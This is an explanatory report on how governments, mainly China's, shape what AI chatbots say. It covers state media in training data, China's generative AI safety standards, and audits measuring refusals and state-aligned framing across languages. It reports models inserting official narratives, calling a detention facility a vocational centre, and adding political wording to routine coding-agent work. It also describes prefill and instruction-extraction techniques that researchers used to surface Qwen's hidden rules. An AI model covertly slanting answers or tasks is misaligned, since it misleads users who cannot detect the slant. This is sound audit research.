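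The Chinese videos persuaded viewers by praising the government's performance. According to Domino Theory, viewers became more likely to believe that the Communist Party delivered growth, stability and competent leaders, but they did not come to see China as a democracy or stop caring about civil liberties. Material about the economy was more persuasive than material about politics. The American videos raised preference for the US political model by only 8 percentage points, perhaps partly because most people already preferred it. Viewers who saw videos from both countries still moved towards China, though less than those who saw only the Chinese ones.

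### A copy of TikTok

Two of the same researchers later obtained nearly the opposite result with American viewers. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of the video app TikTok and recruited over 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes each. One group's feeds contained videos from Chinese state media, mostly CGTN. A second group's contained videos by influencers, who were independent creators posting flattering material about China. A third group saw only videos unrelated to China or politics. One participant in five had to watch every video to the end, while the rest could scroll past videos, as on the real app.

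The influencers made people more favourable to China and improved their opinion of its economy, culture and political system, while state media made people less favourable. On a four-point scale, each extra minute of influencer videos raised favourability by 0.1, and each extra minute of state media lowered it by 0.05. The fall was statistically significant only among people who were free to scroll. It was about as large among those who had to watch, but that group was much smaller, and chance could explain the result (p = 0.14). State media made people in both groups angrier.

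Incerti and colleagues had predicted that state media would help China's image, but they found a backlash. They trace it to videos that criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power, such as clips of China's foreign ministry attacking American tariffs. The most effective influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and new infrastructure.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. The earlier study covered 19 countries but not the United States, and Europeans and North Americans were the least receptive to its Chinese videos. The experiments also measured different opinions. In the TikTok experiment, state media lowered people's general opinion of China but had no effect on their opinion of its economy or political system, which is closer to what the earlier study measured. The remaining disagreement is between a large effect abroad and no effect in the United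 States. A viewer in Nairobi has much less reason than a viewer in Ohio to take a Chinese official's complaint about American tariffs personally.

At the end of the study, participants could sign a petition that commemorated the 1989 Tiananmen protests and condemned the Chinese government. Neither the Chinese state media videos nor the influencers' videos changed how many people tried to sign it.

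### Prior views, visible sources and choice

A broadcast's effect depends on how much its listeners or viewers already know, as well as on how hostile they are. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that NTV had its largest effect on Russians who knew little about politics and used few other sources. Many participants in the 19-country experiment were in the same position with regard to China. Of those who watched only nature films, 43 percent believed that China had a democratic political system, and 48 percent believed that its citizens had the right to free speech, as Mazzocco reports. A state's message is therefore most likely to persuade people who are not hostile to the state and have heard little about it from other sources. Far more people fit that description when the subject is China's domestic politics than when it is a nearby war.

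People can discount a message when they know who it comes from. American newspapers' endorsements of candidates swayed readers when a paper backed a party it usually opposed, but had no significant effect when it backed its usual side. People don't always discount biased advice, even with money at stake. Small investors bought shares on the advice of financial analysts whose employers also did business with the companies they recommended, while large institutions ignored the same advice. Both findings come from studies in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review.

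The experiment can't show whether the influencers succeeded on TikTok because viewers didn't take them for the Chinese state or because they posted more cheerful videos than the state outlets did. All participants had also agreed beforehand that they might see Chinese government material. If hidden origins do help, AI models have an advantage over CGTN, since a product's maker doesn't have to disclose which model it uses.

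Experiments that make people watch a channel can exaggerate how much it persuades people in ordinary life. Incerti and colleagues cite an earlier study by Egami and others in which CGTN was most persuasive to the people least likely to choose to watch it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one person in ten would choose the channel, and that it persuades 2 percent of them but would persuade 20 percent of everyone else. An experiment that makes everybody watch would find a persuasion rate of about 18 percent. In ordinary life, the channel would persuade only 2 percent of its small audience, because most of its viewers already liked China.

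Entertainment partly removes this obstacle. Croatian villagers heard Serbian nationalist messages because they tuned in for the music, and the Americans who could scroll freely watched a larger share of each Chinese video than of the celebrity videos in the same feed. But the researchers had put the Chinese videos in that feed, and on the real TikTok even the influencers' videos about China appear fairly rarely.

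However, wider exposure would not always have helped the sender. RTS made its programmes for Serbs, but they increased the vote for Croatian ultra-nationalists, and West German entertainment seems to have made a rival government more popular. The Chinese foreign ministry's attacks on American tariffs might well please an audience at home. In each case the message reached people who understood it differently from how its makers intended, and a larger audience of the same kind would only have increased the unintended effect.

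## How does a government's position get into a model?

A government can influence a language model's answers only indirectly, because nobody scripts them in advance as editors do for a state broadcaster. State media may end up in the training data of developers in any country. A government can also regulate AI content, and developers then train or filter their models to comply.

### State media in the training text

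*State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports six linked studies that traced Chinese state media from web pages to the answers of American chatbots. The researchers started with two collections of state-coordinated media: about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier project had linked to scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

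Researchers searched for wording from state articles in CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages with about 189 million documents in Chinese. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 86 and 95 percent showed signs of copying. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese total. The share ranged from 3 to 24 percent among documents that named political leaders or institutions, and was close to the average among documents about football or the weather.

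The matching documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one, but that ratio compares copied passages from anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to one. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

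OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized state-coordinated media. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of that media, gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the original. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The researchers estimated that the state-media phrases were less predictable than the common ones, which makes it less likely that the models were just guessing stock phrases.

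A model could memorise such phrases without changing its answers. To find out whether the text has an effect, the researchers took the open-weight model Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from similar dates;
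- general Chinese web pages.

The researchers then gave every version the same training in how to answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. When a version had been trained on 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o picked its answer almost 80 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the extra text had made no difference.

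All three training sets made the model's answers more favourable to China, so some of the change came from training on more Chinese text. The scripted articles had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

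The 80 percent figure shows how often the answers became more favourable, but many of those changes could be small. The experiment also differs from commercial training because Llama 2 was trained on the scripts last, and the most recent training data probably influences a model more. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles what companies do.

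### Asking the same question in two languages

Only the company that makes a commercial model can retrain it without state media in its training data. But a model's answer draws more heavily on text in the language of the question, so the fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated the answers to hide their original language from the nine research assistants who judged them. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

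When AI models judged the answers, the gap appeared in every model tested and was wider in the larger ones. The Chinese version won 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. It won 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Answers in Chinese were often more favorable to Russia and North Korea too.

The fifth study repeated the test with about 950 questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or to Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. In the ChatGPT logs, half of the political requests in Chinese were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a document for work, and only 30 percent were for information or an opinion. A student who wants help with an essay on a party congress may copy the government's phrasing without asking for an opinion of the party.

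One weakness of the language test is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, for reasons unrelated to state media. The sixth study addresses this with 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Poland and Turkmenistan. If national pride explained the gap, it should appear in free countries as well. Instead, where the state controlled the media tightly, the models portrayed governments more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the national language were about as favourable as in English, or less so.

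The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages don't simply produce warmer answers in general. The pattern is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from Norway and Denmark in many other ways, including how much people write online in their languages.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the results of any one study could have other explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six together. Their two collections capture only part of the Chinese state's influence on its media, so the true share of state-influenced text is probably higher than 1.64 percent. They ran most of the tests between 2023 and early 2025, then repeated three of the studies on the newest models available at publication and got similar results.

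A government's position can get into a model without anyone planning it. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments, or that the governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind. The findings may, however, give governments a reason to do so. State media may also be easier to obtain as training data, because state outlets rarely charge readers, while newspapers such as the *New York Times* are suing to keep their articles out of training data.

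Most of the models in these studies are American, so a state narrative can spread across borders without a Chinese model. But training text probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Chinese and American models. Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found R1 more favourable to China on 99 percent of the prompts, in English as well as in Chinese.

### China's content rules

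China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to uphold socialist core values and ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by means such as retraining the model, and report it.

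The Measures contain no test for socialist values. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, supplied one in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SAMR and SAC, the market regulator and the standards administration, followed with a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight come under socialist core values, including terrorism and pornography as well as separatism. The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers.

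A company that follows the two documents has to do four things:

- **Check the training data.** It samples each source, such as a website, and leaves out any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters everything it has collected.
- **Test the answers.** It writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every risk.
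- **Test the refusals.** It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and tries at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second.
- **Keep a keyword list.** The list has at least 10,000 entries, and the company updates it every week. Keywords help to filter training data and to check what users type.

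TC260 made the percentages compulsory but only recommended the sizes of the question banks and the keyword list. The 2025 standard keeps the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass rate in its main text and moves the other figures to an appendix "for Reference". *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes the 5 percent limit on refusals as part of the 2,000-question test, but that limit applies to a separate set of questions.

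The 90 percent pass rate allows a model to fail many political questions. The 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of the eight risks under socialist core values, or at least 400 in total. If a company wrote only 400 such questions, its model could fail 200 of them and still pass, as long as it answered all the other questions acceptably.

A model that refused to discuss Chinese politics at all would fail the refusal test, because the questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". But an answer that harms the national image counts as a violation. The safest way to meet both requirements is to answer in the government's terms, which may be one reason why Chinese models produce state-aligned framing as well as refusals.

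The limit on data sources could also remove a lot of harmless text. If one article in 15 on a foreign newspaper's website broke the rules, a developer would have to leave out the whole site, including the recipes and football reports. However, the standard also counts an entire open dataset as a single source, so the newspaper's articles could still be included as a small part of a huge web collection if they got through the filters. A companion standard, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, deals specifically with training data. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET, the American research centre that translated the draft, had not found a public copy.

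### Enforcement

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe a system in which companies police their own models under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can fine companies or shut them down. From April to July 2025, the regulator ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. It then reported that the model developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS.

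Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek also helped draft the 2025 standard. CSET, which also translated SAMR and SAC's final text, considers it unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

It is hard to prove that the rules cause the slant, because Chinese models also learn from more Chinese text. Pan and Xu tried to separate the two explanations using 145 questions about Chinese politics. If training text were the main cause, asking in English should remove most of the gap between Chinese and foreign models, but the language of the question mattered much less than the model's country of origin. The gap was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, although weaker technology or different commercial aims should have affected those too.

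The timing is also consistent with the regulations having an effect. A version of ChatGLM released before the Measures took effect in August 2023 refused about 10 percent of the questions in Chinese, while the three later Chinese models refused 32 to 60 percent. But ChatGLM also came from a university, which might explain why it refused less often. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that the regulations caused the censorship.

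### Do the rules cover published weights?

On paper, China's generative AI Measures mostly regulate services rather than models, a distinction Compliance Week also draws. Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to that public. Companies also file by service. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and again for its business products, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

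The text of the Measures doesn't support Pan and Xu's stronger claim that every Chinese model needs government approval before release. A laboratory that put its weights on a foreign website and offered no service in China would appear to fall outside the Measures. The 2025 standard does drop the words "within the People's Republic of China" from its definition of a generative AI service, but it is meant to support a filing system that still covers only the mainland.

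In practice, the large developers run chatbots in China, and the tests for those chatbots affect the weights. The standard requires a 90 percent pass rate on the model's own output, before any further processing, so a company can't pass by adding a filter that deletes bad answers. It has to train the model to give acceptable answers, or perhaps steer it with a system prompt, which the standard's wording doesn't clearly rule out.

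If the company then publishes the same model, people abroad who download it get whatever the company trained into the weights. The company could train a less restricted version for foreign users, but that would cost money and might displease the regulator. Webster describes Chinese models as having "some degree of political discipline" in their weights at release.

The 2025 standard also covers models that run on a user's own device. It requires the provider to activate them through official channels, check their output against a keyword list and send regular updates. This could work for a phone maker with its own assistant, but someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get the keyword list.

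The rules may soon broaden. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) think the Chinese government is moving towards a system in which companies could release basic models freely, while frontier models would need a security review and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.

### Where each intervention sits

A developer can apply a political rule at four points, and only two of them are inside the weights.

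| Layer | What someone does there | Example | Does a download include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Selects and filters the documents | Leaving out a website with too much "unhealthy" content | Yes, through its effect on the weights |
| Post-training | Trains the model on approved answers and refusals | Safety fine-tuning under the 2025 standard | Yes |
| System prompt | Adds instructions before the user's message | Telling the model to stay positive about China | Usually not, but a new host can add its own |
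| Outside filter | Blocks a question or deletes an answer | Baidu's Ernie Bot ending a conversation and erasing it | No |

Filtering the data limits what the model learns. If a developer removed every document about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the model would not learn about them and might invent an answer when asked. Post-training changes how the model uses facts it has already learned. People write or grade sample answers, at least one reviewer approves each safety example, and further training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. The facts may remain in the weights, and later fine-tuning could lead the model to state them again.

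American developers can intervene at the same points. Waight and colleagues note that Elon Musk's company xAI admitted that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

It is often hard to tell from the outside which layer produced an answer. In an investigation described by CEIAS, the China Media Project got Qwen3 to produce its own instructions for answering questions. For questions about China, these included "Keep the answer positive and constructive". For questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the instructions were to give neutral and objective answers. Either a hidden system prompt or post-training could explain this.

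Running the downloaded weights without a system prompt would help settle the matter. CEIAS's experiment can't, because it reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts that may add prompts or run altered versions.

### Answers inherited from American models

DeepSeek trained Llama models on R1's answers, a method called distillation. A Chinese developer could also train its own model on an American model's answers. The Chinese model would pick up some of the American company's choices about tone, refusals and politics along with the mathematics and code.

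Suppose a developer collects 100,000 replies from an American model, and 300 of them concern Chinese politics. China's standards treat the replies as training data, so the developer has to filter them. It can then train its own model to give approved answers on Chinese politics. The rules give it much less reason to change the replies about American gun laws or French pensions. The finished model might repeat the official Chinese line on Taiwan and an American company's cautious answer on gun control.

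Some evidence supports this kind of division. Pan and Xu found that Chinese and foreign models behaved more alike on less sensitive topics, though training on many of the same web pages could produce that similarity without distillation. CEIAS's results suggest that the division is not strict, since Kimi and DeepSeek often used official Chinese phrases in answers about human rights or political opposition in countries that had nothing to do with China.

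An American model can also carry a government's position, since GPT-4o's answers about China are more favourable in Chinese than in English. A phrase could therefore pass from a government script to a newspaper, then to an ordinary web page, then into an American model's training data, and finally into a Chinese model through distillation. The Chinese model could acquire the phrase even if its developer had filtered out the original article.

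A developer's later training can probably override much of what a model inherited about China. R1 may have learned from American models, but it was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on nearly every prompt. On other subjects, a Chinese model and an American one may agree because one learned from the other, or because both were trained on the same state media. An audit that treats the American model as neutral will miss any slant the two models share.

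## What do audits of Chinese models find?

Audits of Chinese models regularly find answers that follow the Chinese government's line, and most audits that compare languages find more of these answers in Chinese than in English. Published rates of such answers vary widely, from less than 0.1 percent to 83 percent for DeepSeek's models alone, and much of that variation comes from how researchers designed their tests.

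### Refusals in older models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia that China had blocked individually before blocking the whole site in 2015. A chatbot's answer can change from one attempt to the next, so they asked most models every question in 100 separate conversations.

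When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. The researchers counted refusals by searching for short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", a method that matched human judgement more than 90 percent of the time.

The researchers also counted answers that missed the essential facts. An answer about *1984*, for example, had to say that it was a novel by George Orwell. DeepSeek's model failed this test about 22 percent of the time. Baichuan's model, which refused to answer most often, failed 8 percent of the time, within the 6 to 10 percent range of OpenAI's models.

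Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question or left out the main point, and others made up information. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A model trained on few documents about Liu might make that mistake even if it wasn't trained to hide information about him, and Pan and Xu accept that gaps in the data can cause such errors. DeepSeek's model refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

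Pan and Xu used their own judgement to choose the 30 less sensitive topics, on which Chinese and American models differed less. They then confirmed that people in China could find information about those topics on Baidu's censored search engine. Answer length followed the same pattern as refusals. Chinese models gave shorter answers than American models on the full set of questions, even excluding refusals, but the lengths were similar on the 30 less sensitive topics.

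All nine models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The averages also depend heavily on which models a researcher includes, as Liu and colleagues found in their test of ten models. In Pan and Xu's study, the four Chinese models refused about 35 percent of the time on average, or 26 percent without Baichuan's model.

### Recent models answer more and endorse more

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested the newer generation of Chinese models for Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Ozerov asked them hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in English, Russian, Spanish, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong).

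DeepSeek's latest model still often refused to answer, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. They often endorsed the government's official position instead, though they sometimes criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered that it does and that the United Nations, journalists and several governments had documented the violations extensively.

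Ozerov placed each model on a scale from −1, the least pro-China, to +1, the most. The main chart appears to list 25 models in order of their scores. Ten are Chinese, and six of these take the first six places, with DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025 at the top. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 is seventh, ahead of the other four Chinese models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks one place above the last Chinese model, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro. A model's country of origin is therefore a good guide to its slant, but there are exceptions.

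An answer counts as pro-China on this scale if it agrees with an official position, portrays the government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sides with government authority on a question of values. Accurate answers can meet that definition, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much each one misleads people.

Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. Ozerov suspected that models were inferring from the language what kind of answer the user expected. To test this, Ozerov added a system prompt saying that a company in a particular country was using the model. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the prompt said the company was in mainland China than when it said the company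 was in the United States.

An American who asks in English through an American company's product is therefore likely to get a milder slant than someone who writes in Chinese outside mainland China, for example in Singapore or Vancouver.

The slant also weakened when Ozerov ran Chinese models inside coding-agent software, which lets a model use tools to carry out tasks. But some models added political content to routine work, using official terms that implied Taiwan was part of China. A user who asked for help with an ordinary document might not notice the wording.

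### Questions about other countries

Most audits test Chinese models with questions about China. CEIAS instead used the same 40 questions for 36 other countries and Taiwan, changing only the name. The questions covered subjects such as food, geography, elections, protests and the treatment of ethnic minorities. Some were about a country's position on an international issue, such as the war in Ukraine. In April 2026, CEIAS sent all 1,480 questions to DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, first in English and later in Chinese.

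Claude, an American model, scored each answer from 0 to 3 according to how much irrelevant material about China it contained. An answer scored 2 if such material displaced much of what the question asked for, and 3 if the answer barely dealt with the country the question was about. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi gave one sentence about Australia, then moved on to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party's leadership.

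Excluding Taiwan, 551 of the 5,760 answers in English (about one in ten) scored 2 or 3. On politically sensitive topics, the share was about one in three for Kimi, one in four for DeepSeek, and much lower for Qwen and GLM. All four models gave normal answers to questions about food, geography, history and education.

In the CEIAS test, whether a country was friendly or hostile to China made little difference to whether models inserted Chinese material. This can be consistent with the finding by Liu and colleagues that Chinese models refuse more requests about China than about other countries, because CEIAS did not include China and so could not detect any special treatment of it. CEIAS also measured the insertion of Chinese material, while Liu and colleagues measured refusals to help with political activity. A model may well react to a topic such as protest in every country but react more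 strongly when the protest is in China.

Language had a large effect on three of the four models. The table shows how often answers scored 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

A company that tested GLM-5 only in English might conclude it was nearly free of the problem. Qwen did worst on Taiwan, failing 39 of the 40 questions, although it looks like the safest choice in Chinese. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it first said that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China.

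CEIAS asked each model each question only once per language, and it did not have Claude's scores checked by a panel of people who didn't know which model had written each answer. Its settings made the models' answers as consistent as possible, but rewording a question might still have changed the answer. The score also leaves out errors unrelated to China, so an answer with many mistakes about Estonia would get a 0, the best score, as long as it didn't bring in China.

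### Photographs and four generations of Qwen

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials. The researchers collected 200 pictures on subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and asked the models in Chinese and English to describe them. In some trials they altered the pictures, and in others they named the subject in words without a picture.

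Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, marked every reply separately for refusal and for state-aligned framing. One reply described a column of tanks in Beijing as a "military parade", and another called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center". Yang and colleagues report that a search for words such as "sorry" caught 73 percent of the refusals but less than 5 percent of state-aligned framing like this.

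Claude detected state-aligned framing in 16 percent of the replies in Chinese and 6 percent of those in English. The rate was 12.9 percent for the Chinese models and 4 percent for the other two, Meta's Llama and Pixtral from the French company Mistral. The gap between the two groups was 12.5 percentage points on the 155 most sensitive pictures and 3.2 points on 45 milder ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao. Pan and Xu had found the same pattern in text models.

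Models used state-aligned framing 36.5 percent of the time when a subject was named in words and 9.8 percent of the time when the same subject was shown in a picture. A model that doesn't recognise a dissident's face is unlikely to give the official account of that person, so the lower rate for pictures may not mean the answers are more honest. Recognition also seems to explain why nine of 54 replies to a silhouette made from a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike contained state-aligned framing, while no replies to silhouettes of a cat and a child did.

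Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen, which gave Yang and colleagues a way to look at change over time.

| Model | Refusal | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Later versions refused less overall but gave the government's account much more often, which makes the slant harder for users to notice. But the models also differed in size, and the newest had a different design, so changes in political training may not explain the whole increase. Four generations are too few to establish a trend with confidence.

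Colville and colleagues compared text answers from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 and also found tighter control in the newer model. Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, though it followed the party line on religious freedom and Tibet. Qwen3 refused some questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, which seems to contradict the picture study, where refusals fell. But many of these refusals used the government's official wording, so the model withheld an answer while delivering a state narrative. An audit that assigns each reply to a single category could count them as either refusals or state narratives.

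Answers also varied among languages other than Chinese, but not in a consistent pattern. Qwen3 aggressively defended China's actions in Xinjiang when Colville and colleagues asked in English, but cited criticism by Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when they asked in Thai and Hindi. When asked about China's international reputation, Qwen2.5 listed criticisms in English, Malay and Vietnamese but none in Thai or Hindi.

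Colville and colleagues got Qwen3 to list its rules for questions about China by writing the start of its reasoning. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher who runs such a model can supply the opening words. The researchers wrote that the model needed to remember its training on what to say about China, and then started a numbered list. Qwen3 completed the list and then wrote a glowing account of China's reputation.

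The planted words assumed that such rules existed, and a model will usually continue a list that someone has started, so the list is weak evidence of the wording of Alibaba's training material. The same technique produced neutral instructions for other countries, which is more informative. In the example that Colville and colleagues printed, the model received only the question and the planted words, so a hidden system prompt probably does not explain the rules about China.

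### Evaluations by governments

Colville and colleagues, all from the China Media Project, carried out the evaluation that Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded. They tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of Chinese guidance. Their test was qualitative: they chose questions likely to reveal guidance, and asked a question three times only when they had reasonable doubts about the first answer. The study therefore shows what guided answers look like, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

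The US government's evaluations come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives. The test used 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the models repeated these narratives, since it could mean 4 percent against 1 percent or 80 percent against 20.

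The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump had directed CAISI to study Chinese models in his AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and researchers who had no part in the plan have found a gap in the same direction.

CAISI's next evaluation reported rates, measured as the average share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answer to a question agreed with. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the rate was about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese rate was about the same as for R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 and the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. These rates can't fill in the numbers missing from the earlier comparison because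 CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September.

By mid-2026 CAISI had shifted its focus to other risks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's abilities, its resistance to hijacking, and its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse, but includes no test of political narratives.

Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek in its 2026 report, which inspired the CEIAS experiment. According to CEIAS, the service found that DeepSeek concealed key information and inserted Chinese propaganda when answering questions about Estonia's security. In one of the report's examples, described by the think tank CEPA, DeepSeek was asked about the atrocities in Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian forces occupied in 2022. It vaguely acknowledged international concern and added that "China has consistently supported peace and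 dialogue."

CEPA also describes an audit by Policy Genome that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or introduced misleading details. A Chinese model may therefore repeat Russian state narratives, depending on the language of the question. With only seven questions, though, a single answer changes the share of accurate answers in a language by about 14 percentage points.

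### Why the rates differ so much

Two 2025 audits of DeepSeek produced results at opposite extremes. Meyer (2025) reported in *Fortune* that DeepSeek's chatbot gave an inaccurate answer or no answer 83 percent of the time when NewsGuard, an organisation that monitors the reliability of information, asked it about subjects in the news. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found Chinese state propaganda in 6.83 percent of R1's answers in Simplified Chinese and 0.08 percent of its answers in English, or one English answer out of 1,200.

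| Audit | DeepSeek model | Questions | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | R1 | 1,200 general questions based on news stories | Signs of Chinese state propaganda | 0.08% in English, 6.83% in Simplified Chinese |
| CAISI | R1-0528 | Questions related to Party talking points | Share of talking points the model agrees with | About 26% in Chinese |
| Pan and Xu | A model from early 2025 | 145 questions about Chinese politics | Refusals | About 36% in Chinese |
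| CEIAS | V3.2 | Ten sensitive topics in 36 countries | Material about China displacing the answer | 35% in English, 75% in Chinese |
| NewsGuard, reported by Meyer | Chatbot in January 2025 | Subjects in the news | Inaccurate answers and non-answers | 83% |

The choice of questions probably matters most. Huang and colleagues started with news stories in Traditional Chinese and had an AI model turn each one into a general question without names, places or dates. A story about factory layoffs, for example, would become a question about the wider social effects of corporate downsizing. The Chinese government has no official position on most such questions. R1's rate in Simplified Chinese rose to 23 percent on the questions about geopolitics.

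CEIAS's results vary almost as much within a single experiment, depending on the topic and language. About 10 percent of the English answers across all 40 topics scored 2 or 3. The rate was 24 percent for the ten most sensitive topics in English and 59 percent for the same topics in Chinese. It was 95 percent for a question about each country's policy on Taiwan, asked in Chinese.

Questions about known sensitive subjects are the best way to find out whether a model has a slant at all. But their results greatly overstate how often an ordinary user would encounter it, because few people ask a chatbot about Liu Xiaobo. Huang and colleagues' questions are closer to everyday use, although real users do mention names and places. To estimate exposure, researchers would need a representative sample of users' questions.

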